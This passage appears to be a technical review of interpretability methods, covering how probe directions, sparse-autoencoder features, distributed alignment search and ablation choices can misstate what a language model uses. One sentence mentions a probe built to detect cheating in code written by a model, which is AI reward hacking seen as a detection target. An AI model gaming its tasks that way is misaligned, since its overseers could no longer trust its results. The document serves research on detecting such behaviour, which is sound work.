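The comparison between shared and probe-only features is partly circular. Features entered the shared group because the gradient predicted a large effect on the output, and the same rule kept such features out of the probe-only group. The shared features were therefore likely to change the output more, regardless of what the probe detects.

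Circularity doesn't explain everything, because the 16 features with the largest gradients flipped only 5.4% of answers. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the shared group does better because its features are both active and aligned. But neither ranking measures activity, and they report a correlation of only 0.07 between the gradient ranking and average feature strength. Cancellation between features may matter more, because both rankings use absolute values and can therefore select features that push towards "True" alongside features that push towards "False". The larger shared sets did mix the two, and their flip rate rose to 31% with 96 features removed, then fell to 10% with all 126 removed.

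The activation-aware selection is better evidence because it never uses the model's output. It gives each feature a weight a_i between 0 and 1, chosen so that Σ a_i f_i (w·d_i) matches the probe's score with as little total weight as possible. The 16 features with the highest weights include only 3 of the 16 most aligned features. Removing the 16 highest-weighted features flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 most aligned.

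This may be because a feature's contribution to the probe's score is its alignment multiplied by its strength. Suppose feature A has alignment 0.6 and strength 0.5 on a typical statement, while feature B has alignment 0.2 and strength 10. A contributes 0.3 to the score and B contributes 2, but a ranking by alignment puts A first. Low strength can't be the whole explanation, though. Removing the 16 most aligned features took away 13.9% of the activation's length on average, compared with 5.7% for the shared set, so some of them must have been strongly active.

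Either of two assumptions could have been wrong: that the model uses the information a probe can decode, or that a feature's alignment with the probe's weights measures its contribution. The first holds up in this experiment, because removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers. The second does not, because changing only the rule for selecting features nearly tripled the effect, with the same probe, dictionary, number of features and type of edit. The paper's title points to the first assumption, but the paper reports that the probe direction affects behaviour and limits the failure to rankings that ignore activation. The result is fairly firm for the one model, layer, SAE and task tested.

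The SAE's reconstruction has a normalised squared error of 0.21, so part of the probe's score may come from w·error, which neither ranking includes. This doesn't affect the comparison between two sets of features from the same dictionary. However, reconstruction error ruled out a second test, on a probe for cheating in code written by another model, Qwen3-8B. The SAE preserved only 26% of that probe's score, and Tiwari and colleagues treat the case as a warning to check how much of the score is preserved first.

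The claim that the shared features localise the direction's causal effect is weaker. The shared features produced two-thirds as many answer flips as removing the whole direction, but shifted the probe's score by only 5% on average. If the flips came from losing the probe's signal, a 5% loss should have flipped around 1% of answers. Unless opposite shifts cancelled out in that average, most of the effect must come from parts of the features orthogonal to the probe.

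It is also unclear whether the direction affects the answer because it carries truth. In one sample of 800 statements, the model originally answered "True" 710 times. Removing the shared features changed 86 of those answers (12%) to "False" and 4 of the "False" answers (4%) to "True". Removing a truth signal should push the answers to true and false statements in opposite directions, but a general push towards "False" fits the data better. Zero ablation can cause such a push if the direction's usual value is positive, whereas mean ablation would avoid it.

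*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* describes a clearer case of this problem. In three language models, distributed alignment search found a subspace that seemed to represent whether a sum was correct, and editing it turned wrong predictions into right ones. On new examples, a probe on that subspace predicted the model's own answer perfectly but did no better than chance at predicting the correct answer. The subspace affected the output, but it represented which answer the model leaned toward, not whether the sum was correct.

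### Weights that cancel noise

Probe weights can also mislead when every feature is equally active. Suppose an activation has two coordinates,

h = (s + n, n/3)

where s is the signal, +1 for true and −1 for false, and n is unrelated noise. The weights w = (1, −3) give w·h = s + n − n = s, a perfect probe. The second coordinate carries no information about truth, yet it has three times the weight of the first, because the probe needs it to cancel the noise. A dictionary feature along that coordinate would come top of a ranking by probe alignment.

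*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) borrows two terms for this from brain imaging. A filter is the direction from which a concept is easiest to read, and a pattern is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. In the example, the filter is (1, −3), the pattern is (1, 0), and the cosine between them is 0.32, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A researcher can recover the pattern from a probe by multiplying w by the covariance matrix of the activations. *Decoding the Direction of Bistable Illusory Motion from Source-Reconstructed MEG Signals*, a brain-imaging study, makes this conversion before mapping where in the cortex the information lies.

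Real language models show a gap of similar size. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports results for 150 probes on two models, with a median cosine between filter and pattern of 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. The pattern was nearly the same as the difference between the two classes' average activations, with a cosine of 0.99. The filters also varied more than the patterns did with the questions used for training.

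However, noise cancellation probably doesn't explain the main result of Tiwari and colleagues, because their truth direction comes from regressing the activations on the truth labels, which makes it a pattern. They also rejected an ordinary logistic-regression probe for a related reason, which is that similarly accurate probes can give almost entirely different lists of important features. The probe's accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100% at every strength of regularisation, the penalty on large weights. But the top 30 features with no penalty and the top 30 with the strongest penalty had an overlap of only 0.07 (shared features divided by all features in either list).

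### Earlier evidence that decodable information can go unused

Well before sparse autoencoders, researchers doubted that a model necessarily uses the information a probe can decode from it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For some encoders, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. With one architecture, a probe still recovered tense from such an encoder with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for an encoder trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

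Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. With random starting vectors and ordinary training data, accuracy in the same architecture fell from 82% to 61%, where chance is 50%. The experiment shows that a network can keep information its task doesn't require, but it doesn't test whether the network ignores that information.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether a model uses the information a probe finds, by removing that information. Their method trains a linear probe, projects the activations so that this probe no longer works, trains another, and repeats until no linear probe does much better than always guessing the most common label. They applied it to the last layer of BERT and measured how well the model still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

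| Property removed | Probe accuracy beforehand | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards (about 94% before) | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
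| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them did not hurt BERT's performance. This is a counterexample to the claim that a model uses any information that can be decoded from it, at least for the last layer and for words that BERT could see. When BERT had to fill in a hidden word, removing phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point.

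Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with importance. This is weaker evidence, since it rests on only six properties and the damage exactly follows the number of directions removed. Removing dependency labels does the most harm, but removing 738 random directions, out of BERT's 768, does nearly as much.

A removal experiment can fail by removing too little or too much. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure the first as completeness, how thoroughly an edit changes the target property, and the second as selectivity, how little it changes other properties. They use separately trained validation probes to test the edited activations. Their test case is grammatical number in BERT, as in "the boy with the keys locks the door", where the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys".

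The removal method from amnesic probing scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity in the last layer. AlterRep, which uses the same kind of classifiers to push an activation from singular to plural or back, scored 1.00 and 0.72. If removal is that incomplete, a property may look unused only because much of it remains after removal.

The low score could also come from a validation probe that gives confident but random answers. For a property with two values, completeness is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the validation probe's probability for one of the values. A score of 0.33 means that the probe is about 83% confident on average, but the score doesn't depend on whether the probe is right. Canby and colleagues point out that no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number, so the validation probe is applied to activations unlike any it was trained on.

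The truth experiment, too, may not have removed all the information about truth. Projecting out one direction flipped 18% of answers, but other directions may carry the same information. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found two nearly perpendicular directions in a smaller Gemma model, each of which separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones almost perfectly. If truth also has several such directions, 18% underestimates how much the model uses information about truth.

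### Why a readable direction may not steer

Steering tests a probe's direction by adding it to the activations instead of removing it. In the same model, Galeone and colleagues computed the difference between the average activations for real and invented names. Adding this difference made the model refuse less often and invent more, even though a probe on the same activations separated the two groups perfectly. So using a pattern instead of a filter doesn't guarantee control over the model's behavior.

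One reason is that information can be present before the model uses it, or remain after the model has used it. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer image model to count shapes, with its answer taken from a special summary token. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from this token with over 90% accuracy, but patching the token changed the answer only in the final layers, presumably because attention was still writing to it before then. Patching the tokens at the shapes themselves could change the answer in the middle layers, although a probe read the count poorly from them there. In the final layers, the probe could read the count from these tokens, but patching them had no effect.

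A probe can also fail on a token that affects the model's answer, since the model may combine weak information from many tokens.

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) looked for a similar delay during training. Xun tested six sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, at eight points in training. Probes could read the target variable almost perfectly from the first checkpoint, after 1,000 training steps. Adding the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. Four effects were negative, all within the first 2,000 steps, and one was positive.

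The data give little evidence that representations become causal at all, although the title says they become readable before they become causal. Chance would produce about two significant results in 48 tests, and the only positive one had disappeared by the next checkpoint. Both of the study's pre-registered hypotheses were indeterminate, and a replication on another model family was weak.

The probe's early success may also have come from reading something simple in the prompts, because after 1,000 steps the largest model's own outputs separated right from wrong answers barely better than chance. Xun steered only with probe weights, at one site, so the direction may have mostly served to cancel noise. The results are therefore stronger evidence against steering with a probe's weights than against steering in general.

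Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer a more exact account of what makes an edit work. They measure a concept by the total probability P of the tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Let r be a vector with 1 for those tokens and 0 for all others, p the model's output probabilities, v the added direction, and J the matrix that converts small changes in the activation into changes in the logits. A small edit v changes the logits by about Jv, and the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, then changes P by the covariance of r and Jv under p. A covariance is two standard deviations times a correlation, so

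ΔP ≈ σ_p(Jv) · σ_p(r) · Corr_p(r, Jv)

The first factor, capacity, is how much the edit changes the logits. The second, responsiveness, equals √(P(1 − P)), because r contains only zeros and ones. It is 0.5 when the concept's tokens have half the probability and about 0.1 when they have 1%, so the same change in logits has less effect when the concept is unlikely. The third, alignment, is whether the edit raises the logits of the right tokens.

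In tests on four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it. Capacity was concentrated in about 23 to 47 effective directions, depending on the model, or roughly 1% of the dimensions of the residual stream. Training a probe only to classify doesn't confine it to those directions. All three factors depend on the prompt, so the same direction can steer well in one context and badly in another.

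Shafran and Geva then trained "causal probes", with weights restricted to the 128 directions of highest average capacity. The median steering score, which combines expression of the concept with fluency, rose by 29% overall and by 17% to 118% depending on the model. Detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, so the directions that do little for steering are also largely unnecessary for detecting the concept. But the causal probes often did no better than a simple difference of means, so the gain may come largely from avoiding the drawbacks of probe weights.

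It is also unsafe to infer that a vector represents a concept because it steers the model towards that concept. *Behavior Is Not Representation* reports a test of steering vectors for 950 concepts, which looked for each concept's own dictionary feature in the vectors that steer towards it. That feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, and the vectors with the largest effects were nearly at right angles to the concept's features.

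Geometry alone doesn't reliably predict whether a direction will steer the model. Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between a detecting direction and a controlling one doesn't predict this. In *Predictive Memory Localization*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared several predictors on 3,000 questions. Measures of how well a direction separates the classes added little predictive power. The best predictor of a strong edit's effect was the model's response to a weak edit along the same direction.

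## A learned direction that moves the output more than the whole state does

A probe's direction may fail to steer a model because the probe isn't trained to affect the output. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction specifically for its effect on the output. Patching that single direction often changes the output more than patching the whole activation, even though the whole-activation patch makes the same change along that direction. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-activation patching.

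If a larger effect is stronger evidence that a site carries a concept, DAS has isolated the concept better than a cruder method could. But researchers have also proposed that the effect may be larger because the patch opens a pathway that the network normally leaves unused, because the direction overfits its training examples, or because the training objective favours large effects.

### A disconnected direction plus a dormant one

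In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov and colleagues proposed the unused pathway. They studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to avoid that name.

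The source prompt swaps the first two names, so the repeated name comes second, but "Mary" is still the right answer. If the source prompt's position signal enters the base run, the later heads should avoid the second name in the base prompt and favour "John".

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for this signal in the residual stream after layer 8, and another in the hidden layer of the layer-8 MLP, which earlier research had found to contribute little to the task. They measured how much each patch reduced logit("Mary") − logit("John"). A 100% reduction means that the model no longer prefers either name on average.

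| What was patched | Cut in logit difference | Answers changed to the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Learned MLP direction, connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned residual direction, connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

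The learned MLP direction removed nearly half of the model's preference for the right name, whereas patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened that preference.

A patch along a direction has an effect only if the source and base differ along it and later computation responds to it. Makelov and colleagues point out that these two properties can come from different directions. The MLP's hidden layer has 3,072 numbers, which a matrix converts into 768 before they enter the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer therefore have no downstream effect.

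Let a be a unit direction in this ignored space along which source and base differ by s. It is disconnected, meaning that it correlates with the concept but cannot affect the output. Let b be a dormant unit direction perpendicular to a, meaning that changes along b would affect the output, but source and base do not differ along it. Patching along a or b alone does not change the output.

Now patch along their sum, v = (a + b)/√2. Source and base differ by s/√2 along v, so the patch adds

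(s/√2) v = (s/2) a + (s/2) b

The first term has no effect, but the second moves the activation along b, which ordinary inputs never do. If the direction is instead a·cos α + b·sin α, the activation moves by s·cos α·sin α along b, which is largest when a and b have equal weight.

A toy network shows the same effect. It turns an input x into the hidden values (x, 0, x) and computes its output with the weights (0, 2, 1), so the output is x. The third neuron carries the signal, the first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the third neuron unchanged and gives the hidden values (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5.

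The MLP direction fits this account. Its disconnected and connected parts have similar lengths, 0.65 and 0.75, and patching along the connected part alone cuts the logit difference by only 13.5%. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, DAS found a direction with an even larger effect. So the direction exists because the layer sits between two groups of heads, not because of anything the layer learned.

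Makelov and colleagues also discuss a rival explanation, that the MLP might contain two real subspaces whose effects cancel, such as (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Patching only one of them would then reveal its effect. They consider this less likely because the patching effect persists with random weights, and because strong features that cancel almost exactly are probably uncommon.

They recommend running DAS in the residual stream, through which all information at a token position must pass. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and selects subspaces by how statistically independent they are of one another, not by the size of their patching effects. This criterion should exclude the pair above, since the values along (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 rise and fall together.

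However, the residual direction also had a larger effect than the whole residual stream, 140.7% against 123.6%. Makelov and colleagues regard this direction as faithful to the network's computation, and it still produced a cut of 127.5% without its disconnected part. So a dormant pathway in an irrelevant layer can't be the general explanation.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Their main argument is that activations vary across inputs in many dimensions, and training does not keep this variation out of the dimensions that the next matrix ignores. A good direction will therefore usually have a disconnected part too, and removing that part may weaken the direction's effect.

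They illustrate this with the toy network. The third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), is the one that carries the signal, but most of it lies in the null space of the output weights. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector has only 20% of the original effect. The test that exposed the MLP direction would therefore also reject the correct direction.

The 20% figure holds only if the shortened vector keeps its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the subspace the vector spans, which requires rescaling it to length 1, here (0, 2, 1)/√5. Source and base differ along this unit vector by 1/√5 per unit of input, and the output changes by √5 per unit along it, so the patch has its full effect. Rescaling therefore removes the loss in this network, although Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that it would make the loss larger.

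Rescaling doesn't fix the test, though. The connected part of the "illusory" direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 rescales to the same vector and also passes, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels are artificial in the toy network, since rotating the hidden coordinates swaps the roles of the two directions. They defend the labels for real MLPs, where a similar rotation would mix components with different functions.

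Wu and colleagues also object to the metric. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They say their own work routinely gives much higher rates, and cite around 85% in a study of another model, Alpaca. They note that even a fall in probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would halve the logit difference. But GPT-2's average logit difference on this task is about 3.3, so a 46.7% cut reduces the odds in favour of the right name from roughly 27:1 to 6:1. Several components contribute to the position signal, so a patch to one of them can matter without changing the answer by itself.

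The reply is most convincing about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed facts recalled by a larger model, GPT-2 XL. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may represent only "return the source's answer", and that DAS, like any trained model, needs separate test data. The name experiment doesn't have this flaw, because its test prompts used new names, objects and sentence templates.

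Wu and colleagues also repeated the name experiment. Their learned direction changed 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, close to the original results. A researcher who looked only at changed answers would not have been misled about the MLP.

The two patches still conflict after the reply. Patching the learned MLP direction shifted the logits substantially, while patching the whole MLP did not. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case of this kind as evidence of "latent causal structure". That is reasonable for studying what the network can be made to do, but not for studying which parts it uses on these prompts.

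### Why a part can exceed the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) derives when changing part of an activation moves the output more than changing all of it, and by how much. The output score is the logit of the source's answer minus the logit of the base's answer. Let w be the gradient of this score, and let Δ = h_source − h_base be the difference between the two activations. To first order (ignoring curvature), adding a vector u to the activation changes the score by w·u.

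Whole-state patching adds Δ, so its effect is w·Δ. Patching along a unit direction d adds (d·Δ)d, so its effect is

e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

These effects sum to w·Δ for any complete set of orthogonal directions. One direction's effect therefore exceeds the total exactly when the other effects combined move the output the opposite way.

To find the largest possible effect, let θ be the angle between w and Δ, and let d lie between them at an angle φ from Δ. Then

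e(d) = |w||Δ| cos φ cos(θ − φ) = ½|w||Δ| [cos θ + cos(θ − 2φ)]

This is largest at φ = θ/2, where d bisects the angle between w and Δ. The maximum is |w||Δ|(1 + cos θ)/2, compared with |w||Δ| cos θ for the whole state.

Suppose |w||Δ| = 1 and cos θ = 0.2, an angle of about 78°. The whole state has an effect of 0.2. The best direction has an effect of 0.6, three times as much, and the rest of the state has an effect of −0.4.

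An example in coordinates shows where the excess comes from. Let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0.2, 0.98). Patching along the bisector moves the activation by (0.6, 0.49), and patching along the perpendicular direction moves it by (0.4, −0.49). The source and base have the same second coordinate, but the output is very sensitive to it, so the bisector patch's movement of 0.49 in that coordinate produces 0.48 of its total effect of 0.6. Patching along the perpendicular direction has a negative effect because it moves the second coordinate by the same amount in the opposite direction, which needn't reflect an opposing mechanism in the network.

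If θ is 90°, the whole state has no effect, but the bisector has an effect of ½|w||Δ| because it combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one. At smaller angles, the bisector inflates an effect that the network does produce. In the toy network, cos θ is 1/√10, so the best direction would have about 2.1 times the effect of the whole state. The "illusory" direction there has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so comparing effect sizes would not expose it.

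One learned direction d normally has to work for many pairs of prompts. Its average effect is dᵀMd, where M is the symmetric part of the average of wΔᵀ. The largest eigenvalue of M is the largest average effect a single direction can have, and the sum of the eigenvalues is the average effect of the whole state. If the best direction differs between pairs, the largest eigenvalue can be smaller than the sum. On a version of the name task with twenty names, no single direction had a larger effect than the whole state in any model, but subspaces of 16 or more dimensions did.

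### Changing only the training objective

The network and the prompts determine which effects are possible, and the training objective determines which of them DAS learns. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, the negative log probability of the source's answer. Since this loss keeps falling as the answer becomes more probable, it rewards effects larger than the network's own.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this at the readout, the last layer's output at the last token. Only normalisation and the conversion to logits follow, so patching the whole state there reproduces the source run's answer exactly and has the same effect, T, as replacing the entire prompt. They trained DAS with different objectives from the same random starting directions, in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters.

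In 1,124 of the 1,168 combinations of model and task, the effect of some single direction could exceed T. DAS with a cross-entropy loss learned a direction whose effect exceeded T in 1,096 of them, and the median effect was between 1.64T and 3.00T, depending on the model. With a squared-error loss that penalised any departure from T, the median distance from T was only 3.0%.

This result is partly built into the objective, since a loss that targets T should produce an effect near T. It shows that the size of a learned effect depends on what the researcher trained for. Squared error may still not find a more faithful direction, because many directions can have an effect of T, including the "illusory" one in the toy network.

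A less circular prediction used the angle, measured before training, between the average change in the activation and the direction the output depends on. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7°, which implies a maximum effect of about 3.3T. The angle predicted the largest effect on test prompts to within a median of 2.1–5.6% per model, excluding Gemma-2, which compresses its logits and fits the first-order account less well.

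Overfitting is a plausible alternative explanation. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) compared DAS with whole-component patching on sentences such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", where "who" is the object of a later verb. Patching gave consistent results on sentences with new vocabulary and a new template, but DAS did not. For attention outputs, DAS scored lower than patching even on familiar kinds of sentences. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that DAS probably learned features of its training set.

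Their finding explains why DAS does badly on unfamiliar sentences but not why it does too well on others. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested held-out templates for the name task with two names and found that DAS exceeded T in all 13 cases. A shift that all prompts share will pass a held-out test even if the network never produces that shift.

On Kumon and Yanaka's out-of-distribution sentences, however, the median effect of DAS fell to 0.45T. In more than half of these cases, even the best direction found on the training sentences no longer had an effect larger than T. Overfitting and inflation are therefore separate problems, and overfitting can hide inflation.

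### Inside the network and on CausalGym

Patching one position in one layer before the readout usually has only part of the total effect, so G, the effect of patching the whole state, has to be measured at each site. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it in six small models. Patching the direction that DAS learned with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than G at 16,489 of 18,221 sites (90%).

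In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judges the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", and the source prompt replaces "sweet" and "cherished" with negative words. Patching the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 moved the answer by 0.09T, but patching only the learned direction moved it by 0.86T. With the later attention patterns frozen at their values from the base run, the learned direction's effect fell to 0.09T. The direction had mainly made the last word attend more to "cherished".

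Across all sites, freezing attention removed 58% of the excess but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching. Much of the excess therefore passes through attention, a route that the whole-state patch barely uses. This resembles the hidden pathways that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* attributes to unnatural activations.

The simple geometry is less accurate here. It only partly predicts which sites have the largest excess, and at 4,894 sites at least one DAS run exceeded the predicted maximum. The objective still matters, since a squared-error objective with G as its target gave effects close to G.

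A comparison without DAS provides the clearest evidence that the excess depends on the direction rather than on better localisation. Outside the name tasks, patching along the difference between two classes' average activations gave 0.88 times the summed effect of whole-state patching, and patching along the average gradient gave 0.93 times. Patching along the bisector of these two directions gave 2.11 times, although nobody had trained the bisector to find a concept.

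CausalGym ranks methods by the size of their effects. In its published results, DAS scored a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as whole-state patching, depending on model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swapped the token positions of the base and source prompts, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. On the ten unaffected tasks, DAS scored higher than whole-state patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. On the 19 affected tasks, correcting the code raised the scores of probes and differences of means to near that of whole-state patching, and DAS stayed above it.

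CausalGym also reports a control that subtracts each method's score on arbitrary labels. By this measure, DAS was no better than whole-state patching on the median task at seven of nine model sizes. DAS's first place in the ranking is therefore weak evidence that it locates concepts better.

Another published score above 100% is less certain. A DAS direction for sentiment scored 109.8% in Pythia-1.4b, at a site where patching the whole state must score exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment and got 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the true value may not exceed 100%.

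The problem remains if we count changed answers, as Wu and colleagues prefer. DAS exceeded T in 1,103 cases at the readout. In 555 of them, it also had significantly higher accuracy than whole-state patching. In another 317, both methods got every test pair right, so accuracy could not show the difference.

### Reporting a learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check with three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

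1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, either alone or as the effect it adds when one other part of the sentence is patched in the same layer, whichever is larger on the training pairs.
2. Report the ratio of the learned effect to this reference. If it is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected.
3. If the reference is not reliably above zero, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

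They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention frozen. The whole check takes at most five patched runs per test pair and no gradients. For the film review, it gives the following results, in multiples of T:

| Site | Learned effect | Whole-state reference | Learned effect, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
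| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | 0.01 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

The learned direction at "sweet" captures part of an effect that the network produces. DAS finds a small effect at "I", but there is no sign that the network uses that site.

The reference can miss a site that the network uses. If three parts of a sentence carry the same information and any one of them is enough, patching one or two may change nothing. Whole-state patching can also exceed the total effect, T, when it mixes activations from two prompts. On a sentiment task, it reached about 120% of T at the adjective and verb positions in Pythia-410m. So a ratio near 1 doesn't prove that the network uses a given direction.

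### Which explanation the conflict supports

The readout results rule out locality as the general explanation. Every path to the answer passes through the readout, so the researcher cannot have picked the wrong site, yet DAS exceeded whole-state patching there in nearly every case where a single direction could do so. The excess also occurs in a linear toy network, so nonlinearity isn't necessary. A flexible map isn't necessary either, because a single direction is enough to produce an excess. Sutter and colleagues had suggested that flexible maps might learn the task themselves, after observing learned maps that scored above the network's own accuracy.

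A dormant pathway explains the MLP case well, and attention provides a similar pathway at many sites inside the network. No such pathway can form at the readout, because no attention heads or MLPs come after it. The training objective explains more of the cases, but only together with the geometry, because an objective that rewards large effects can inflate them only if some direction has a larger effect than the whole state.

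The broken assumption is that the size of a trained patch's effect measures how much the network itself uses the site. This conclusion is firm at the readout, where the reference is exact and changing the objective changes the result, but somewhat weaker inside the network, where G may miss redundant information.

Real cancellation between features could produce the same numbers. Suppose the input changes two features, Δ = (1, 1), and the output responds to them with weights w = (1, −0.8). Patching the first feature has an effect of 1, and patching both has an effect of 0.2. The first feature would be part of the computation even though patching it has five times the effect of patching both. Comparing the two effects can't distinguish this case from an artefact of the objective, but a researcher can test for cancellation with prompts that change only one feature.

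Tanyel and Ayvaz did this for six tasks on whether a verb agrees in number with its subject. CausalGym's pairs change the noun as well as its number, for example from "senators" to "minister", and changing the noun might have opposed the effect of changing the number. With pairs that changed only the number, the median effect of DAS was 1.20T to 2.14T, depending on the model, compared with 1.17T to 2.09T on the original pairs. The change of noun was therefore not the cause, although these prompts can't separate number from other features of plural nouns.

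## Ablation results that depend on the replacement value

Ablation requires a replacement value but no learned direction, and the choice of value can determine the result. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used ablation to compare rival accounts of how GPT-2 small completes a range of years. The worse account got the higher score in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros.

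Disagreement between ablations that use different replacement values isn't enough to establish that zeros push later layers off-distribution, though that is a common diagnosis. The replacement values also differ in how far they move the activation and in what information about the input they carry.

### Three replacement values, three rankings

The ranking of components can change with the replacement value, as in a toy network whose output is A + B + |C|. On ordinary inputs, A is 9 or 11, B is −2 or 2, and C is −3 or 3, independently and with equal probability. The table gives the average squared change in the output when a researcher replaces one component.

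| Component | Zero | Mean | Resampled value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Each method ranks a different component first. Zero ablation ranks A first because A is always near 10, although it hardly varies with the input. Mean ablation ranks C first because C's mean is 0, a value that C never takes. Resampling ranks B first and assigns C no importance, which is reasonable because the network discards C's sign.

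Resampling can also exaggerate a component's importance. Li and Janson describe a classifier with only two possible inputs, x and x′, which relies on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, the classifier should give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value from x′ while the classifier processes x, the value is natural but carries false information about the input, so the classifier becomes certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

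Li and Janson ranked all 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs in GPT-2 small by importance on the name task, using zeros, means, or resampled values as replacements. They compared each ranking with one from counterfactual ablation, which takes replacement values from the same sentence with random new names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zeros and 0.83 for both means and resampled values.

How badly resampling disrupts a run depends on the prompts. All the year prompts share one template, so a value from another prompt is inserted at the same kind of word it came from. The name prompts have several templates, so a value from a verb may be inserted at a name. Li and Janson give this as the reason resampling does much more damage on the name task.

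The choice of replacement value matters more when a researcher replaces most of the network, as in tests of circuits. A circuit is a set of components, or of connections between them, that is supposed to be enough for some behaviour. To test its faithfulness, a researcher replaces everything outside it and measures how well the circuit reproduces the model's output. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that the published circuit for the name task scores lower with resampled values than with means, though the difference was significant only when whole components, rather than single connections, were replaced. The paper concludes that the algorithm a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation method. For example, means still supply whatever all the prompts have in common, so the circuit doesn't have to compute it.

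Changing the replacement value can reduce a circuit's accuracy to zero. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes circuits for completing Python documentation, found by taking replacement values from altered prompts. When the replacement values were means instead, the circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B had an accuracy of 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92.

Two replacement values may lead to different circuits even if the model has only one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, with common words in some prompts and rare words in others. The circuits differed in structure, even between repeated runs on the same kind of prompt, but they worked about equally well on each other's prompts. Interpreting a conflict between replacement values therefore requires comparing what the circuits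 do as well as which parts they contain.

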